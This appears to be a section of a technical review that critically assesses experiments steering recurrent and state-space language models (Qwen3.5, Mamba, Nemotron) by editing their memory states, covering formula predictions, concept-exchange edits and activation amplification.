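The formula's predictions were about the right size overall, but they could not show which edits would have large effects and which small ones. The median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.08, but the correlation between the two was only 0.162. The appendix gives an R² of −0.06, which the main text prints as 0.06. The negative value must be correct, because a correlation of 0.162 limits R² to about 0.03.

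The formula's R² was −0.05 on Qwen3.5-4B and −0.07 on Mamba-2. These results are about the same as the single-position result on the 0.8B model, where the formula is supposed to work, but Young treats them as failures to transfer to other models.

### Removing a write

Young ran the deletion test described earlier on a head in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B. At the 150 positions where the atom, F412, was active, the deletion lowered the linked word's log-probability by a median of 0.116, making the word about 11 per cent less likely. The mean drop was three times as large, at 0.349, so the deletion had a much stronger effect at a few positions than at the rest.

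The model was never close to producing the word, "space", at these positions. The word's median rank was 68,485 before the deletion and 77,444 afterwards, in a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

The way Young chose the word also weakens the result. Young added up each word's drops across the atom's positions and picked the word with the largest total. Among so many words, at least one is likely to show a large drop by chance, so the test is convincing only if Young chose the word using positions other than the 150 in the test. The edit also removed the model's whole write, including any part the atom does not describe, so the drop cannot show what the atom alone contributes.

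### Making a word appear in generated text

In the next experiment, Young tried to make the model produce a chosen word. Young wrote the formula's direction at three consecutive positions, making each write three times the size of the model's own. The model then generated 20 tokens, each the most likely next token, and a trial succeeded if the chosen word appeared among them.

For words that the unedited model ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the success rate rose from 33.3 to 100 per cent. Young also tested three other groups of words that did not fit the context, most of them ranked 10,000th or lower. These words moved thousands of places in the ranking, but the model produced none of them. Across all four groups, which were equal in size, the rate rose from 8.3 to 25.0 per cent, entirely because of the first group.

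The first group's 300 trials provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials would. The full experiment used 30 prompts, five positions and eight target words, so each group had only two words per prompt. The paper does not report whether these words changed from prompt to prompt. If the words stayed the same, the rise to 100 per cent was measured with only two words.

The success rates also changed in steps of exactly one third, from 33.3 per cent without an edit to 66.7 per cent with an edit 1.5 times the size of the model's write and 100 per cent at three times. At six times, the overall rate of 16.7 per cent implies a rate of 66.7 per cent for the first group. These steps suggest that large blocks of trials succeeded or failed together.

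Young compared the edited runs only with unedited ones. Three oversized writes could change the text in many ways, and the target words already appeared in a third of the unedited continuations. Random edits of the same size would show how much of the improvement depends on the direction the formula gives.

The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2. In 3,600 trials, target words appeared no more often than before, and the median change in their log-probability at the first step was about zero. Young's explanation is that the formula needs the multiplicative gate of Gated DeltaNet. But Mamba-2 also multiplies its state by a decay factor, and the surviving fraction should be easier to calculate because Mamba-2 has no erase. The cause may instead be how the reading reaches the logits, or it may be the shape of the edit, since Young treats Mamba-2's write as a diagonal update rather than an outer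 product.

### Changing the number of line breaks

Young also tried to change the layout of text generated by Qwen3.5-4B. In each of layer 9's 32 heads, Young chose the ten atoms whose average activation at sentence boundaries most exceeded their average activation on other tokens. Young then strengthened these atoms in the state while the model wrote 400 tokens for each of 40 prompts.

| Edit | Strength relative to average activation at boundaries | Line breaks per text |
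|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.8 |
| Boundary atoms | 2 | 12.7 |
| Boundary atoms | 5 | 11.2 |
| Boundary atoms | 10 | 13.4 |
| Random atoms | 10 | 19.0 |

The largest reduction, a third of all line breaks, remained statistically significant after correction for testing several strengths. Amplifying random atoms slightly increased the number of line breaks, so the effect depends on which atoms the researcher amplifies.

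The experiment shows that editing the state can control the output, but it does not test the formula, which played no part in choosing the atoms. Before seeing the result, a researcher could just as easily have expected stronger boundary atoms to produce more line breaks. It is also unclear where the atoms came from. The paper says they transferred from the smaller model without retraining, but that model has only 16 heads per recurrent layer.

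In layer 12 of the same model, Young amplified atoms that were more active on proper nouns, but the share of capitalised words fell only from 8.62 to 8.52 per cent. These atoms barely distinguished proper nouns from other words, with activation differences about a tenth as large as those of the boundary atoms. Young concludes that this kind of steering needs atoms that clearly separate the target behaviour from everything else.

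### Exchanging one concept for another

Wang and Reid, in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, edited many more states at once. For each word, their state lens gives the direction of change to the state that raises the word's score fastest on average. To replace one concept with another, such as Canada with Brazil, they edited the state along both words' directions. They did this at every token of the prompt and, in most experiments, in every recurrent layer in the middle half of the model.

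Let a be the direction of the old concept, b that of the new one, both of length one, and x the state written out as a list of numbers. The researchers compared three edits:

- Coordinate exchange swaps the amounts of a and b in the state.
- Signed transfer adds (x·a)(b − a), which removes the amount of a and adds the same amount of b.
- Sign-guarded transfer adds |x·a|(b − a), which always pushes from a towards b.

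Suppose a is (1, 0), b is (0, 1) and the state is (3, 1). Exchange gives (1, 3), and both kinds of transfer give (0, 4). All three edits increase the second number, as intended.

The state can also contain a negative amount of the old concept. With a state of (−3, 1), exchange gives (1, −3) and signed transfer gives (0, −2), so both reduce the amount of the new concept. The guarded edit gives (−6, 4), which increases it. Exchange also reduces the amount of the new concept whenever the state already contains more of it than of the old one. For example, it turns (1, 3) into (3, 1).

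The guard prevents such reversals. Each guarded edit changes the amount of b minus the amount of a by 2|x·a|(1 − a·b), which is never negative. But this holds only for the state at the moment of the edit, and later layers can still transform the change.

Repeated edits widen the difference between the methods, because each token starts from the state left by the previous edit. If little else changes between two tokens, a second exchange undoes the first. A guarded edit never reverses itself, but it can grow. In the example with (−3, 1), the second edit gives (−12, 10) and the third gives (−24, 22). Decay and similarity between the two directions both slow this growth.

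### Naming the new concept

Wang and Reid first tested whether an edit could make a model name the new concept. Each prompt gave a few examples of categories and members, then asked for a member of another category, such as a country. The target was a valid answer that the unedited model ranked below tenth. The table shows how often the target entered the top five when they edited only the recurrent states.

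| Model | Trials | Coordinate exchange | Signed transfer | Sign-guarded transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 7.0% | 7.2% | 65.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 728 | 1.0% | 15.8% | 90.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 621 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 78.7% |

Edits in random directions, of the same size as the guarded edits, succeeded in less than 3 per cent of trials. When the researchers also made guarded edits to the residual stream, the success rate was between 93 and 100 per cent in all four models.

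Signed and guarded transfer differ only in the absolute value, so comparing them most directly shows the guard's effect. The guard helps a lot in the state but can hurt in the residual stream. In Mamba-1's residual stream, signed transfer succeeded in all 446 trials and guarded transfer in 417. In the transformer Pythia, signed transfer succeeded in all 399 trials and guarded transfer in 298.

The guarded edits to the state may succeed partly because they are larger. To test this in Mamba-2, Wang and Reid fixed the size of each edit at about 0.026 per cent of the state's size. The target still moved up the ranking in 332 of 335 trials and never moved down, but it reached the top five in only 49, compared with 258 at full size. Random directions never succeeded. Reversing the full-size edit never succeeded either, and it moved the target down in every trial. The edit's direction therefore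 reliably raises the target, but most of the high success rate depends on the edit's size.

In another experiment, the researchers injected a word's direction into the state while the model processed a question about whether it detected an injected thought. They also supplied the start of an answer, which said that the model detected a thought about a certain word and left the model to name the word. Nemotron's top prediction for the next token was the injected word in 93 of 99 trials, and Mamba-3's was in 49 of 101. Mamba-2 predicted the word in 4 trials and Mamba-1 in none. Injecting the direction into Nemotron's residual stream instead never made the word its top prediction. An edited state can therefore determine a later word in some models, but the experiment does not test whether a model can detect an edit, because the researchers supplied the claim of detection.

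### Using the new concept in an answer

Getting the model to name a concept is a weak test of understanding, because each word's lens direction comes from the derivative of that word's score. If a researcher pushes the state far enough in the direction that makes "Brazil" more likely, the model should eventually say "Brazil".

Two-step questions are harder. If a prompt requires the model to identify Brazil and then give the language spoken there, replacing Brazil with Mexico should change the answer to Spanish. The table shows the results of guarded edits on 90 such questions, separating answers to the changed question from cases in which the model only named the new concept.

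| Model | Correct without an edit | State only: new answer | State only: concept named | State and residual stream: new answer | State and residual stream: concept named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 27 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 5 | 31 | 1 | 73 |

When the researchers edited both places, the models mostly named the new concept instead of giving the answer that followed from it. For a question about Einstein's first name, replacing Einstein with Newton should have given "Isaac", but all four models answered "Newton". Coordinate exchange in both places gave the new answer 6 to 15 times. When it failed, the first token of the original answer usually stayed the same.

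The low scores partly reflect how few of the questions these models can answer. Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 questions correctly without an edit, so 16 new answers is a considerable number if it can answer about as many of the changed questions. For one of the 16, the unedited model already gave the target answer. Mamba-1's low score for state edits is hard to compare with the others because the researchers edited only 12 of the 33 recurrent layers in the middle half of that model.

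Two edits can also interfere with each other in Mamba-3. In one question about an animal's nose, the researchers replaced the elephant with a snake, which should change the answer to "tongue". Editing only the state produced that answer, but when they also edited the residual stream, the model answered "snake". All 16 edits that had succeeded with the state alone failed when the second edit was added, and in 11 of them the model named the new concept instead.

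One possible explanation is that the residual edit raises the concept's logit so much that it exceeds the answer's. This fits the result of editing only the residual, after which the model gave no new answers and named the concept 63 times. The weaker signed transfer did not show the same interference. It produced 12 new answers when applied to the state alone and 14 when applied to both the state and the residual. But Wang and Reid did not measure the concept's probability, so they could not test this explanation.

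The state edit can also interfere with the residual stream edit. In Nemotron, guarded edits to the residual stream alone gave 16 new answers, but adding the state edit reduced this to one. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, both edits together gave slightly more new answers than the state edit alone. The results therefore do not show that editing either the state or the residual stream is generally better for changing a model's reasoning.

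The choice of lens also affects how well the edits work. With signed transfer, directions from the readout-only lens, which leaves out the route through later states, gave 19 new answers in Mamba-3, compared with 12 for the full-path lens. In Mamba-1, with all 33 layers edited, the readout-only lens gave 7 and the full-path lens gave 1. Edits in random directions gave 1. It is not clear why the full-path lens, which accounts for more of the state's future influence, produced less effective edits in these tests.

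### Amplifying a layer's activations

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) amplified what one layer already computes instead of inserting a chosen word or concept. They then measured whether the model did better on general tests.

In Mamba-130M, the researchers chose layer 20 because a method that splits the model's weights into sparsely used parts showed a spike in entropy there, which they interpreted as a bottleneck. They selected the 668 of the layer's 768 "activation subspaces" whose values varied most across texts, and set each to zero in turn to measure how much next-token accuracy fell. They then multiplied the 435 most important subspaces by five and the next 155 by two.

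The paper describes this as an edit to the activations of "mixer.ssm", the recurrent part of the layer. These activations are probably the output of the recurrent computation at each token, not the state the layer carries forward. The state of one Mamba-130M layer has 24,576 numbers, whereas 768 is the width of the model's residual stream. Also, multiplying the carried state by five after every token would, ignoring decay, enlarge old content almost ten million times in ten tokens, and the model would probably stop working. If the edit does apply to the output, it changes what each token reads from that layer's memory without changing the memory itself.

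Sunku Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks. In RULER tests on texts only 1,000 tokens long, the smallest Mamba's accuracy rose from 84 to 92 per cent at finding an item in the text and from 66.7 to 76.0 per cent at answering questions.

The paper's results for Mamba on the instruction-following test IFEval are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports a 17.5 per cent improvement on this test, its largest for Mamba. But in the experiment that compares different places to edit, Mamba scored 72.5 per cent both without steering and with the chosen edit in layer 20. It scored between 59 and 69 per cent with edits to neighbouring layers, and 67 per cent with edits to randomly chosen subspaces in layer 20. This comparison shows that the chosen edit did less harm than the alternatives, but not that it improved the model.

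The method also relies less on understanding the memory than the edits by Young or by Wang and Reid do. The researchers chose the factors of five and two because they worked best on training text among the values tried between 0.1 and 100. The method gives no way to predict which words an edit will make more likely.
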